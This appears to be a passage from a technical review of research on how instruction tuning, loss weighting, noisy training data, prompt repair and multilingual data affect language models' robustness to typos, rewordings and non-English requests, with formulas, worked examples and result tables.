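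ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · | log [ P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ] |

Each term compares a response's probability given the prompt that produced it with its probability given a different version of that prompt. Dividing by Lⱼ stops long responses from dominating. POSIX is the average of ψ over many prompts.

Suppose a prompt has a clean version and a misspelt one, and the response to each has 10 tokens. The first response has a log-probability of −5 after its own prompt and −8 after the other, so it contributes 3/10 = 0.3. The second has log-probabilities of −6 and −7, so it contributes 1/10 = 0.1. Then ψ = (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2.

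The table shows POSIX for spelling errors alone, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on open-ended requests from Alpaca. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are mostly of historical interest.

| Model | MMLU, base | MMLU, tuned | Alpaca, base | Alpaca, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.146 | 0.246 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.123 | 0.184 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.065 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.195 |
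| OLMo 7B | 0.197 | 0.527 | 0.355 | 0.646 |

On open-ended requests, all four tuned models were more sensitive to spelling than their bases. A sensitivity index of 0.246 means that the probability of each token changed by a factor of about 1.28 on average, compared with 1.16 for an index of 0.146. On multiple-choice questions, tuning made no difference to the sensitivity of the two Llama models. However, when the prompt included one worked example, the index for Llama 2 fell to 0.026 for the base model but only to 0.048 for the tuned one, making the base model clearly less sensitive.

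The researchers also tuned the Llama 2 base model on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written in many different templates. Its sensitivity to template changes on MMLU fell from 1.12 to 0.229, far below the 0.809 of Llama's own chat version, but its sensitivity to spelling errors rose from 0.083 to 0.113. Mistral showed the same pattern. The team suspects that FLAN's variety of templates explains the gain. If so, the result favours surface diversity in training data, but it also suggests that diversity of one kind, such as templates, doesn't protect a model against variation of another kind, such as spelling errors.

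POSIX does not measure response quality, so a base model that gives the same useless reply to every version of a prompt gets an excellent score. The index can also rise if tuning makes a model more confident of one particular wording, even when its answers to the clean and misspelt prompts are equally helpful. The results are good evidence that tuned models react more to spelling errors in open-ended requests, but weaker evidence that their users get worse answers.

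### The weight on prompts and responses

The same team later found a way to make tuned models less sensitive without changing the data. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, started from the mask that leaves only the response in the loss. They replaced it with two weights between 0 and 1, λₚ for the tokens of the prompt and λᵣ for those of the response:

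loss = − [ λₚ · Σ log P(prompt tokens) + λᵣ · Σ log P(response tokens) ] / (number of tokens with a non-zero weight)

Ordinary instruction tuning weights the loss on prompt tokens by λₚ = 0 and the loss on response tokens by λᵣ = 1. Suppose a prompt has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, and the response has 40 tokens with an average loss of 1. The ordinary loss is 40/40 = 1, all of it from the response. With λₚ = 0.2 and λᵣ = 0.6, the loss is (0.2 × 30 + 0.6 × 40)/50 = 0.6. A fifth of that comes from the prompt, so the model also learns a little about what requests look like.

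The researchers trained 525 models, one for each combination of five base models, three datasets and 35 pairs of weights. Two of the datasets were LIMA and a cleaned version of Alpaca, which are the kind of clean data that the strong claim is about. They measured POSIX on altered versions of 5,000 Alpaca prompts, with changes to spelling, wording and layout. Ordinary weights produced the least sensitive model in only 1 of the 15 combinations of base model and dataset. Models trained with ordinary weights were often more sensitive than their base models, and for Llama 3 8B this was true on all three datasets.

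This is the best evidence for the strong claim, because each tuned model differs from its base only by a known round of training on a known dataset. Its flaw is that some of the models had trained on the test prompts. A model that has memorized the original prompt may respond differently to an altered version for that reason alone. But Llama 3 8B was also more sensitive than its base after training on LIMA, which draws on other sources.

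Lower response weights consistently reduced sensitivity. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that a high weight makes the model memorize patterns in the responses. They also found that ordinary tuning lowered the probability the model assigned to prompts, even though the loss didn't include them, while the probability of responses barely changed in most of the models they examined. The best weights raised the probability of prompts again for the Llama and Gemma models. The team thinks that poorer modelling of prompts may harm comprehension, which is a reasonable guess, but they didn't isolate this effect.

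The best weights for ordinary performance raised the average benchmark score by a relative 6.55 percent over ordinary tuning. The researchers chose these weights separately for each model and dataset after seeing the results, so a developer choosing them in advance should expect a smaller gain. They recommend a moderate response weight to balance performance and sensitivity. The same clean examples made a model more sensitive or less sensitive depending on the loss function, so if tuning did make these models less tolerant of bad input, the training method was partly responsible.

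### Banning the comma

*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) found far larger differences between base and tuned models in a different experiment. Models answered 40 ordinary questions, such as how vaccines work, with and without a trivial restriction. Each of the eight restrictions banned commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", words like "however", or a combination of these. GPT-4o compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side and rated how comprehensive each was.

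All seven tuned models gave less comprehensive answers under the bans, with losses from 17 percent for a Mistral model to 48 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. A larger Llama model lost 35 percent and a smaller one lost 26 percent. Ten human raters, who didn't know which answer was which, found losses of similar size. In a smaller sample, the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones, so they weren't just more concise.

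On average, the three base models changed by +7 percent (Qwen), −8 percent (Llama) and −11 percent (Mistral). Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues describe this as no systematic loss. That is fair for Qwen, but some individual bans had large effects. Banning "the" made the Llama base model's answers 23 percent worse, while banning lists made them 12 percent better. The Mistral base model got worse under seven of the eight bans, and its tuned version lost only 6 points more. Base models also start from much weaker answers, and those answers don't get worse if the model ignores the ban.

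Two further experiments looked for the cause. In the first, the model answered freely and then rewrote its answer to obey the ban. For Llama, the rewritten answers kept 96 percent of the original length, compared with 49 percent when the model had to obey from the start. For Mistral the figures were 91 and 52 percent, and for Qwen 59 and 13 percent. The models could therefore write long answers under the ban, at least in most cases, but didn't do so when they met the ban along with the question. The researchers call this a failure of planning. (Qwen managed only 40 percent without commas even in two steps, so it seems to have had some real difficulty with the task.)

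The second experiment used linear probes, simple formulas that predicted the length of the answer from the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt. For five tuned models, the best probes explained between 51 and 94 percent of the variation in length before the model had written a word. On two base models, the probes did worse than always guessing the average length. This fits the idea that a tuned model settles early on a short or a long answer. But two thirds of the prompts contained a ban and the rest did not, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting the ban. The result shows that the activations contain information about answer length, but it shows less about how the model uses that information.

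A wording ban changes what the right response is, so it isn't input noise, and the researchers themselves distinguish their bans from rewordings of the same request. A model might answer much worse when it can't use commas and still understand "fligt". But the experiment does bear on the last premise in the argument for small, clean sets, that a manner of answering learnt on tidy prompts carries over to others. Here it carried over badly. When the researchers told Qwen only to leave out its usual opening remark, its answers shrank from 448 words to 113. If a good answer can depend so heavily on a familiar opening, it might also depend on a familiar kind of prompt, but that needs a test with misspelt prompts.

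### A tolerance that tuning creates

The strongest result on the other side comes from tokenization, the step that cuts text into tokens. Most models use byte-pair encoding. The developers start with single bytes, which for English means single letters, and merge the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large body of text into a new token. They repeat this thousands of times and store the merges in order. Applying the merges in that order always cuts a given text the same way, so "cat" is always one token in the training data if the merges produce one. But the vocabulary also contains the pieces, so a researcher can feed the model the same word as "c" and "at", or as "c", "a" and "t". The training data probably never contained the word cut that way.

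*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with the text split into smaller pieces than normal. When the text was split at random, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7 percent and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1 percent. When every letter was separate, they kept 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 percent, respectively.

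Given requests cut into single letters, the OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 base models wrote near-nonsense. At most 32 percent of the words they produced were among the 10,000 most common in English. One began its reply to a recipe request with "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues checked the published versions from each stage of training and found that most of the improvement over the base models came with instruction tuning, before any preference training.

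They then tuned a small Llama base model themselves and changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the tuning | Result with letters separated |
|---|---|
| None | Spelling score 0.786 |
| Prompt included in the loss | Still fluent |
| Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels instead of the chat template | Still fluent |
| No labels or template at all | Spelling score 0.070 |
| Chat template around two halves of a response, with no real request | Spelling score 0.181 |

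The tolerance therefore depends on separating the user's turn from the assistant's, and on those turns containing a real request and a real response. Leaving the prompt out of the loss isn't necessary.

Two simple tests suggest why base and tuned models respond differently to words split into unusual tokens. The Llama 3.1 base model repeated such words correctly 90.8 percent of the time, almost as often as the tuned version at 92.0 percent. But both models did little better than chance at telling a real misspelling from a correctly spelt word that had been split unusually. Both apparently recognise the word but treat it as misspelt. The base model continues a text in the same style, so it adds misspellings of its own. The tuned model has learnt to write the assistant's turn well, whatever the user's turn looks like.

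This is evidence against the strong claim in its general form, because tuning on orderly examples gave the model a tolerance for odd tokenization that its base lacked. It doesn't settle the question for typos, because a typo changes the text as well as how it is split into tokens, while an odd tokenization changes only the split. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) therefore tests typos separately. The explanation should still apply to misspelt requests, since a base model should be even more likely to continue real misspellings with more misspellings. A customer who types "can u move my fligt" would probably prefer the tuned model's reply.

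Base models' tendency to imitate bad spelling also helps to explain why the studies disagree. In the MulTypo experiments, a base model often only had to choose an option after seeing three examples of how to do so. That left little room for imitation, so the tuned model's main advantage, that it imitates less, hardly mattered. The same advantage decided the result when Zheng and colleagues measured free writing without examples.

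### What else changes between a base model and its tuned version

Even if every study had found tuned models more brittle, clean data would be only one possible cause. A published base model and its tuned version can differ in the kinds of task they have seen, response style, preference training, reinforcement learning, loss, number of training steps and chat template. The prompt format often has to differ too, because a base model has no assistant's turn to fill. The comparison changes all of these at once, and developers rarely publish enough to separate their effects.

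Comparing groups of models, rather than each base model with its tuned version, makes the effect of tuning harder to isolate. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) reports that tuned models are more resilient than base models. But its evidence comes from prompts with altered instructions, such as asking for four responses instead of two, and relies largely on absolute accuracy, where tuned models already have an advantage on the unaltered prompts. Only four of the base models appear with a tuned partner. The other tuned models, which range from 1 to 14 billion parameters, have no base model to compare with.

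Tuned models also differ greatly in how much bad input affects them. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models on short requests to a virtual assistant, with random typos added. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3 points. Its predecessor Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which is the same size and more accurate on clean requests, lost nearly nine times as much. The test used a single random set of typos, so the exact ratio may not hold. But if two tuned models from one developer can differ by about ten points, a gap of a few points between a base model and its tuned version is weak evidence about the effect of tuning in general.

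The two studies that trained their own models avoid most of this. Both kept the base model and the data fixed, but Chatterjee and colleagues varied the loss while Zheng and colleagues varied the template. Each team could make a model more or less tolerant without adding typos to its training data. Neither varied how clean the prompts were, so neither could test whether that also matters.

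## Does training on misspelt and scrambled instructions help?

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) varied how clean the training prompts were. They used 122,806 examples from three public datasets: 52,002 from a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, 55,793 from Super-Natural Instructions (a collection of language tasks), and 15,011 from the human-written Dolly. They corrupted the instructions in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the examples. They left the responses unchanged, along with any text the instructions applied to, such as a paragraph to summarize.

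They used six kinds of corruption in equal shares:

| Corruption | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter, easier to understand form. |
| Delete function words | Rewrite given paragraph shorter, easier understand form. |
| Delete a quarter of the words | Rewrite the paragraph in a shorter, to understand. |
| Shuffle a quarter of the words | Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier, the to understand form. |
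| Replace a quarter of the words | Rewrite the previous paragraph in a new, easier to understand it. |
| Insert a quarter more words | Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter form, easier than to understand form better. |
| Misspell a quarter of the words | Rewrite the givdn paragraphu in a shorter, easier to understand frm. |

The two deletions here follow the paper's rules, and the other examples come from the paper itself. BERT, an older language model, chose the replacement and inserted words.

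The team tuned the base models of Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) in a single pass through the data. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They then tested the models on MMLU, the mathematics problems of GSM8K, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. As in training, they corrupted between 0 and 100 percent of the test instructions in the same six ways.

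### A loss in one model

The most striking result comes from Qwen 7B on BBH, when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. On clean instructions, it scored about 67 with or without tuning. With every instruction corrupted, it scored 54.9 without tuning, 50.6 after tuning on clean instructions, and 54.8 after tuning on half-corrupted instructions. Corruption therefore lowered the score by 11.8 points without tuning, 16.2 after clean tuning, and 12.2 after half-corrupted tuning.

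This supports the strong claim, that clean data removes existing robustness. The gaps are easy to compare because the clean scores are nearly equal. Training on corrupted instructions prevented the loss of robustness but didn't make the model more robust than its base.

The other models don't show this loss. The table gives BBH scores with every test instruction corrupted, both when the models reasoned first and when they answered directly.

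| Model | Test | Untuned | Tuned on clean | Tuned on half corrupted | Tuned on all corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Reasoning | 54.9 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen 7B | Direct | 14.5 | 43.2 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Llama 8B | Reasoning | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| Llama 8B | Direct | 40.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen 72B | Reasoning | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 72B | Direct | 15.8 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
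| Llama 70B | Reasoning | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Llama 70B | Direct | 51.3 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.4 |

Even for Qwen 7B, the result reverses when the model answers directly. Tuning on clean data raises its score on corrupted instructions by almost 29 points, and tuning on half-corrupted data does slightly worse. Much of the gain from clean data probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form, since the untuned model scores only 31.0 when answering directly, even on clean instructions.

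Chance could also explain part of the loss. The published standard deviations come from three runs, but they are zero for every model on clean MMLU instructions. The runs therefore seem to differ only in how the test was corrupted, which would mean that only one model was trained on each mixture. Llama 8B's score on clean BBH instructions varies between 62.7 and 66.2 across the five mixtures with no obvious pattern, so a difference of 4.2 points is weaker evidence than the small standard deviations suggest. The evidence for a real effect is that Qwen 7B's loss appears at every level of test corruption and shrinks as the share of corrupted training instructions rises from zero to a half.

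Alajrami and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit substantially from training on corrupted instructions, while smaller models benefit inconsistently. Their scores support this for Llama 70B but hardly for Qwen 72B. After training on only corrupted instructions, Llama 70B scored 72.8 on fully corrupted MMLU, compared with 71.4 after clean training, and it also gained half a point on clean MMLU. The other three models, including Qwen 72B, gained half a point or less on fully corrupted MMLU.

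Averaging over six kinds of corruption may hide a larger benefit for one of them. If the training raised the score on misspelt instructions by six points and left the other five scores unchanged, the average would rise by only one point. The main results don't separate the six, so they give little evidence about misspellings in particular.

### Mathematics scores that rise with corruption

The GSM8K results are hard to interpret because more corruption shouldn't raise a score, but here it does. After clean tuning, Qwen 7B solved 80.6 percent of the problems when none of the instructions were corrupted, 12.6 percent when a quarter were, 24.5 percent when half were, 34.6 percent when three quarters were and 44.6 percent when all were. All four models show this pattern, tuned or untuned, and Alajrami and colleagues don't explain it.

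Dividing each score by the share of corrupted instructions gives about 50, 49, 46 and 45 percent, as would happen if the model solved roughly half of the corrupted problems and got no credit for the clean ones. A fault in the scoring or in the assembly of the test could produce this, but that is a guess. It seems safest to ignore the partly corrupted tests. On the fully corrupted test, training on only corrupted instructions instead of clean ones made no real difference, with Qwen 7B's score going from 44.6 to 45.1 and Llama 8B's from 28.1 to 27.8.

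### Instructions with every word out of order

In a smaller experiment, the same team tuned Llama 8B on the Alpaca examples alone and shuffled the words of every instruction until no coherent phrasing remained. With clean test instructions, the model trained on completely shuffled instructions scored 62.3 on BBH and 58.0 on GSM8K, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 for the model trained on the original instructions. These differences are within about one or two standard deviations, but the shuffling evidently did no harm.

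The researchers suggest that the model can infer the task from the rest of the example. An English sentence followed by its French translation shows what the task is even if the instruction is gibberish. If so, models learn little from the wording of instructions during tuning, which would explain why corrupting it usually makes so little difference in either direction. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* found something similar with grammar mistakes such as "is" for "are". Qwen2's score for answering clean questions rose from 68.0 to 70.6 when 40 percent of the training examples contained these mistakes.

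Training on corrupted instructions also did not generally make the models less truthful. On clean prompts from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, three of the four models gave more truthful and informative answers after training on only corrupted instructions.

### A small gain on programming problems

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, studied different kinds of error separately. They tuned small code models on about 30,000 programming examples whose prompts were either clean or altered with typos, synonyms, changes of tense and other rewordings. They then measured how often a model's first program passed the tests.

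Tuning on altered prompts gave a smaller relative drop from clean to altered problems than clean tuning did, but the improvement looks modest in the scores themselves. After clean tuning, the models averaged 30.9 percent on clean problems and 26.3 on altered ones. After tuning on altered prompts, they averaged 29.9 and 26.8, one point lower on clean problems and half a point higher on altered ones. By the break-even formula for deployed accuracy, tuning on altered prompts raises overall accuracy only if more than 1.0/1.5, or about two thirds, of users' prompts are messy. Results also varied widely between models. On altered problems, one version of CodeLlama improved from 25.4 to 29.3, while DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model tested, fell from 45.2 to 42.4.

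Compared with clean tuning, tuning the small model StarCoderBase-1B only on character errors, including swapped letters and changed capitals, raised its score on such errors from 14.3 to 15.6 but lowered its clean score from 21.3 to 17.9. Tuning on a mixture of all the kinds of change beat character errors alone on both, with scores of 16.6 and 20.2, so variety helped this model more than training only on the kind of error being tested. Liu and colleagues got the best balance when they altered 50 to 70 percent of the training prompts, so a developer probably shouldn't corrupt them all.

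### Do people write like this?

Deleting function words is fairly realistic, because people leave out small words when they type in a hurry, as they do in search queries. Deleting words at random is unrealistic, because it can also remove the words that carry the meaning. Deleting a quarter of the 11-word sample instruction removes about three words. If "rewrite", "shorter" and "easier" carry the meaning, the chance that a random deletion of three words spares all of them is (8 × 7 × 6)/(11 × 10 × 9), or about 34 percent. In the other two-thirds or so of cases, the instruction loses part of the request while the response still satisfies all of it, which is closer to label noise than to input noise.

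Replacing words causes the same problem. "Rewrite the previous paragraph in a new, easier to understand it" no longer asks for a shorter version. In test examples from Alajrami and colleagues, Llama 70B, after training on only corrupted instructions, correctly answered a question about adjective order that began "Which sntnc has the correct adjectivee order". It answered wrongly when BERT had replaced "correct" with "following", and when deletion had removed "sentence" and "order". It isn't fair to count those two failures as a lack of robustness, since a person might not have understood the questions either.

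The researchers say that shuffling a quarter of the words imitates hurried typing, but people in a hurry mostly swap letters, not words. Most people also misspell far fewer than one word in four, and the wrong letters here are random, unlike those in MulTypo, which imitate keyboard slips.

A typing mistake in Japanese or Chinese can produce a correctly written but wrong word, because writers usually type sounds that an input program converts to characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) argues that such errors get little attention in studies based on inserting, deleting and swapping characters. It also describes READIN, a Chinese test that includes speech recognition errors and typing mistakes in pinyin, the system for writing Chinese sounds in Latin letters.

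Artificial noise can still be useful, as it was for the translation systems, but Alajrami, Tan and Aletras tested their models only on the six corruptions used in training. Their experiment can't show whether any benefit would carry over to real users.

### Training a model to treat rewordings alike

Another approach adds a term to the loss that rewards the model for responding in the same way to different wordings of an instruction. An early example is *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* by Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023). They collected 319 instructions for standard test tasks, written by 36 graduate students. On five instruction-tuned models of the time, average accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with the students' wordings than with wordings from the training data. One of the models, Flan-T5, even did better on average with a familiar instruction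 for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar one for the right task.

To reduce this sensitivity, the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase about a thousand instructions and trained on the loss

loss = −log P(answer | instruction) + λ · KL

where λ is a constant and KL is the divergence between the model's predictions after an original instruction and after its paraphrase. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1 after the original, but 0.6 and 0.4 after the paraphrase. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23, and it falls to zero when the two predictions agree. The researchers kept the model's own weights frozen and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before the prompt.

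This raised Alpaca's accuracy on unfamiliar wordings of a varied set of tasks from 42.9 to 46.6 percent, and a smaller Flan-T5's from 51.9 to 53.7 percent. Training all the weights on the paraphrases without the extra term lowered Flan-T5's accuracy to 42.3 percent. Training on more wordings is therefore not enough if the additional training damages the model in other ways.

*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024) introduced CoIN, which compares internal activations instead of predictions. It adds a loss term that pulls together the activations for two wordings of the same request and pushes apart those for requests that look alike but mean different things. Ideally, "can u move my fligt to tusday" would be close to "Please move my flight to Tuesday" and far from "Please move my flight to Thursday".

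Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested whether these extra terms are worth adding. They trained four base models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others from different kinds of task. Each dataset came with several templates that varied the wording and layout of the same task. Besides CoIN, they tried PPCL, a more recent method that, like the 2023 loss, penalizes differences between predictions.

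Both methods mostly failed to beat ordinary training on varied templates, which helped the small models a good deal. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.210 on the worst template for each test after training on one template per dataset, and 0.363 after training on all of them, with a single template in each batch. (The scores measure overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.) Extra passes over the single-template data didn't close the difference, so more training alone doesn't explain it. This supports the view that surface diversity matters, at least for changes of wording. The larger Llama model didn't benefit reliably, and several methods lowered its score on the worst template.

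Sadrieh and Štefánik also investigated why the extra terms added so little. CoIN separated equivalent requests from different ones very well when it had the answer along with the prompt, as it does in training. Most of that advantage disappeared at the end of the prompt, when it had no answer to draw on, as in deployment. PPCL made the Llama models' predictions more consistent on the kinds of task they had trained on, but not on new kinds.

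Putting every template for an example into one batch also worked poorly. The templates pulled 57 to 64 percent of the weights in conflicting directions, and the gap between the best and worst template shrank mainly because the best one got worse. Under every method, that gap was still 40 to 57 percent of performance. The extra terms might do somewhat better with more tuning, since Sadrieh and Štefánik didn't adjust the terms' strength for each model. None of the templates contained typos, and the earlier FLAN results suggest that training on varied templates may not help models handle misspelt instructions.

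### Repairing the prompt instead

A developer can also correct the prompt before the model answers it, without changing the model. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, gave a model a few examples of damaged and restored instructions and asked it to restore a new one. In one version, the model repeated this up to five times, stopping when the text no longer changed. They tested Llama 3 8B and the older Flan-T5 on three classification tasks. A search program picked the most harmful errors it could find, so the test was harsher than one with ordinary typing errors.

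The table gives the average relative drop in accuracy, with character errors such as "clahsify" and with whole words replaced by near-synonyms.

| Method | Character errors | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Model corrects the instruction once | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Up to five corrections | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Up to five, by a model trained to correct | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Vote over several rewritten instructions | 3.7% | 13.0% |
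| Training to align internal activations | 5.3% | 11.3% |

A single correction removed about four fifths of the damage from character errors, and further corrections added almost nothing. On these errors, a single correction did much better than a method related to CoIN that trains the model to align its activations. With replaced words, it removed only a quarter of the damage, presumably because nothing looks misspelt. A model trained on 2,900 pairs of damaged and restored texts did better on replaced words but worse on typos. Correction made almost no difference to accuracy on clean instructions.

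Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared training with other ways of making models less sensitive to prompt format, using 8 models and 52 tasks. They varied only the format, such as capital letters, separators and the numbering of options. Tuning on varied formats made the models much more accurate than giving them two worked examples, but it significantly reduced the spread between the best and worst formats for only one model. Adding a consistency loss gave even worse results.

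The most effective method was batch calibration, which reduced the spread for six of the eight models and improved accuracy for all eight. It estimates how strongly a format biases the model towards each answer, by averaging over a batch of questions, and subtracts that bias. If a format leads the model to give "yes" an average probability of 0.7, a question where "yes" gets 0.6 is below average, so the corrected answer is "no". The method needs almost no extra computation, but it works only where there is a fixed list of answers, and it assumes that those answers are fairly balanced. If "yes" is right nine times in ten, the correction removes a justified preference. When Seleznyov and colleagues unbalanced the data in this way, the performance of batch calibration fell more than that of any other method.

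### When repair is enough

Repairing typos could make noisy training unnecessary when the message still contains everything needed to recover its meaning. The cost depends on how often the developer has to make repairs. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues repaired fixed instructions, which a company might write once and apply to thousands of texts, so the extra call costs almost nothing per text. Customers' messages are all different, so each needs its own call. Correcting a 15-word message before a 200-word reply is cheap, though it adds a delay. Correcting a long document may cost more than answering a question about it, because the model has to rewrite the whole document.

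Noisy training, by contrast, is inexpensive, because a script can corrupt the instructions, and it adds nothing to the cost of each reply. Even a small benefit could therefore justify it, unless it lowers the score on clean instructions, as it did for the code models.

A simpler repair is to add a line to the prompt. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* includes one that warns of possible typos and asks the model to work out the intended meaning before answering. This needs no second call, so it makes sense to try it before retraining. A model that reasons at length won't necessarily correct typos without being asked. GPT-5.4, for example, lost more accuracy to them with its reasoning setting on high.

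Repairing a message can't restore information the user never typed. If the model completes the cut-off flight request while correcting its spelling, the corrected version will give the assistant no sign that anything was missing. For such requests, developers need training examples in which the assistant asks the customer which flight to move.

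## Which languages the training data must cover

A customer in Delhi might write to the travel company "meri flight Tuesday ko kar do", an ordinary Hindi request to move a flight to Tuesday. The message is in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, and two of its words are English. It has no typos, but a filter that keeps only English would discard it, along with roughly half of WildChat. Losing such messages from the training data could hurt the customer, depending on how much of what a model learns from English examples carries over to other languages.

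### A few dozen examples in other languages

Early experiments suggested that very little non-English data is enough. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) added 3,640 examples to LIMA's 1,000 and translated them all into 11 languages. They used this data to tune PaLM 2, which Google had pretrained on hundreds of languages. For each language, a judge model compared the tuned model's answers with those of a model tuned entirely in that language, so a score of 50 means the two were equally good. Replacing 40 English examples with ones spread over the other 11 languages clearly improved the answers in those languages. In a second experiment, a similarly small number also helped with six languages that the tuning set left out. When the team divided a fixed number of examples among more languages, the average score on unseen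 languages rose to almost 50 with four languages and then levelled off.

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, found much the same for models pretrained mostly on English. They tuned Llama 2 on 3,200 English conversations, then replaced 200 at a time with conversations in another language. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 6, and an answer in the wrong language automatically got 1. Adding one language greatly improved answers in most other languages, and the gains levelled off at three languages, including English. Multiple-choice tests showed no consistent gain, so much of the improvement evidently came from replying in the user's language. PaLM 2, by contrast, replied in the right language after English-only tuning.

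The exceptions were Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which are rare in Llama 2's pretraining text. The model's answers in these languages looked convincing at first but were mostly nonsense, however many languages the tuning set contained. A version with 70 billion parameters did better but still poorly. Kew and colleagues conclude that a little multilingual tuning teaches a model to reply in the user's language, while pretraining determines whether it can answer sensibly in that language. Their conclusion extends the superficial alignment hypothesis to languages.

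### Newer models and harder tasks

Later work shows that a few dozen examples are too few for some tasks. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025), Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues combined 10,000 English examples with up to 5,000 in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving on general requests and summarization at about 400 examples per language, but kept improving on mathematics up to 5,000. A 35-billion-parameter model did almost as well with English alone.

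In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) carried out 220 fine-tuning runs on base models of up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were school mathematics and API calling, where the model chooses a software function and fills in its arguments. They added translated examples without removing any English. Compared with English-only training, adding one language raised median accuracy in that language by 9.3 points on API calls and 8.4 on mathematics. Languages missing from the training data gained 3.4 and 1.6 points, and English gained 0.9 and 3.4. The bilingual sets were twice as large as the English ones, so some of the gains may come from extra practice on the same problems. However, the team trained each model for up to six passes and kept its best version, so extra practice is less likely to explain all of the gains.

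A model trained on nine languages did as well in Spanish or Japanese as one trained on that language and English, even when that language wasn't among the nine. For Bengali and Swahili, leaving the language out significantly hurt performance in over a third of comparisons. Dhaliwal and colleagues recommend collecting at least some examples in languages like these two.

Replacing English training data with data in other languages can make a model worse in English. *Multi-SFT* (2026) compares a multilingual training set with one that has a larger share of English. Seven of nine models did better on multilingual tests with the multilingual set, and seven of nine did better on English tests with the other set. Most of the English losses were modest, but one model with 1.7 billion parameters gained half a point on multilingual tests and lost almost five in English. The *Salamandra Technical Report*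 (2025) describes a failed attempt to tune on all the open data in every pretraining language. Results got worse in Catalan, Spanish and English, the languages the developers cared about most. The developers also lacked the capacity to curate so much data, so bad examples may have contributed as much to the decline as the number of languages.

*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Swahili or Telugu alone made Qwen3 models far worse at tasks in English, while training on any other single language, or on several together, did not. Many models also lost much of their ability on difficult mathematics when the training data had no English prompts, so the data has to include English too.

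### Why tuning carries over, and where it stops

The usual explanation is that pretraining gives a model shared internal representations. If an English request and its Hindi translation produce similar activations, tuning that changes how the model handles one should also change how it handles the other. *RomanLens* (2025) gives some evidence for this in English-centric models. Their middle layers seem to hold language-independent concepts, which the last layers turn into words. For several languages written in non-Latin scripts, though not Chinese, Latin-letter versions of the words appear in the last six or seven layers before the native-script versions do.

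A model can share representations between languages only if it has already learned them. The table shows GPT-4o's average ratings, from 1 to 5, of answers from two of the models in Shimabucoro and colleagues' experiments. Aya has a strongly multilingual base, and the researchers suspect that Llama was pretrained on less multilingual text. The first figure in each pair is for English-only tuning, and the second is for tuning with 5,000 examples added in each of the four other languages.

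| Test language | In the added data? | Aya 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Yes | 3.90 → 4.08 | 3.38 → 3.71 |
| Japanese | Yes | 3.48 → 3.73 | 1.71 → 2.35 |
| Korean | No | 3.44 → 3.81 | 1.54 → 1.98 |
| Arabic | No | 3.31 → 3.43 | 1.44 → 1.71 |

Llama with 5,000 Japanese examples did much worse in Japanese than Aya with none. Answers in the wrong language got a 1 here too, which may explain some of Llama's low ratings. For users of a language like Japanese, a different base model would help more than better post-training data.

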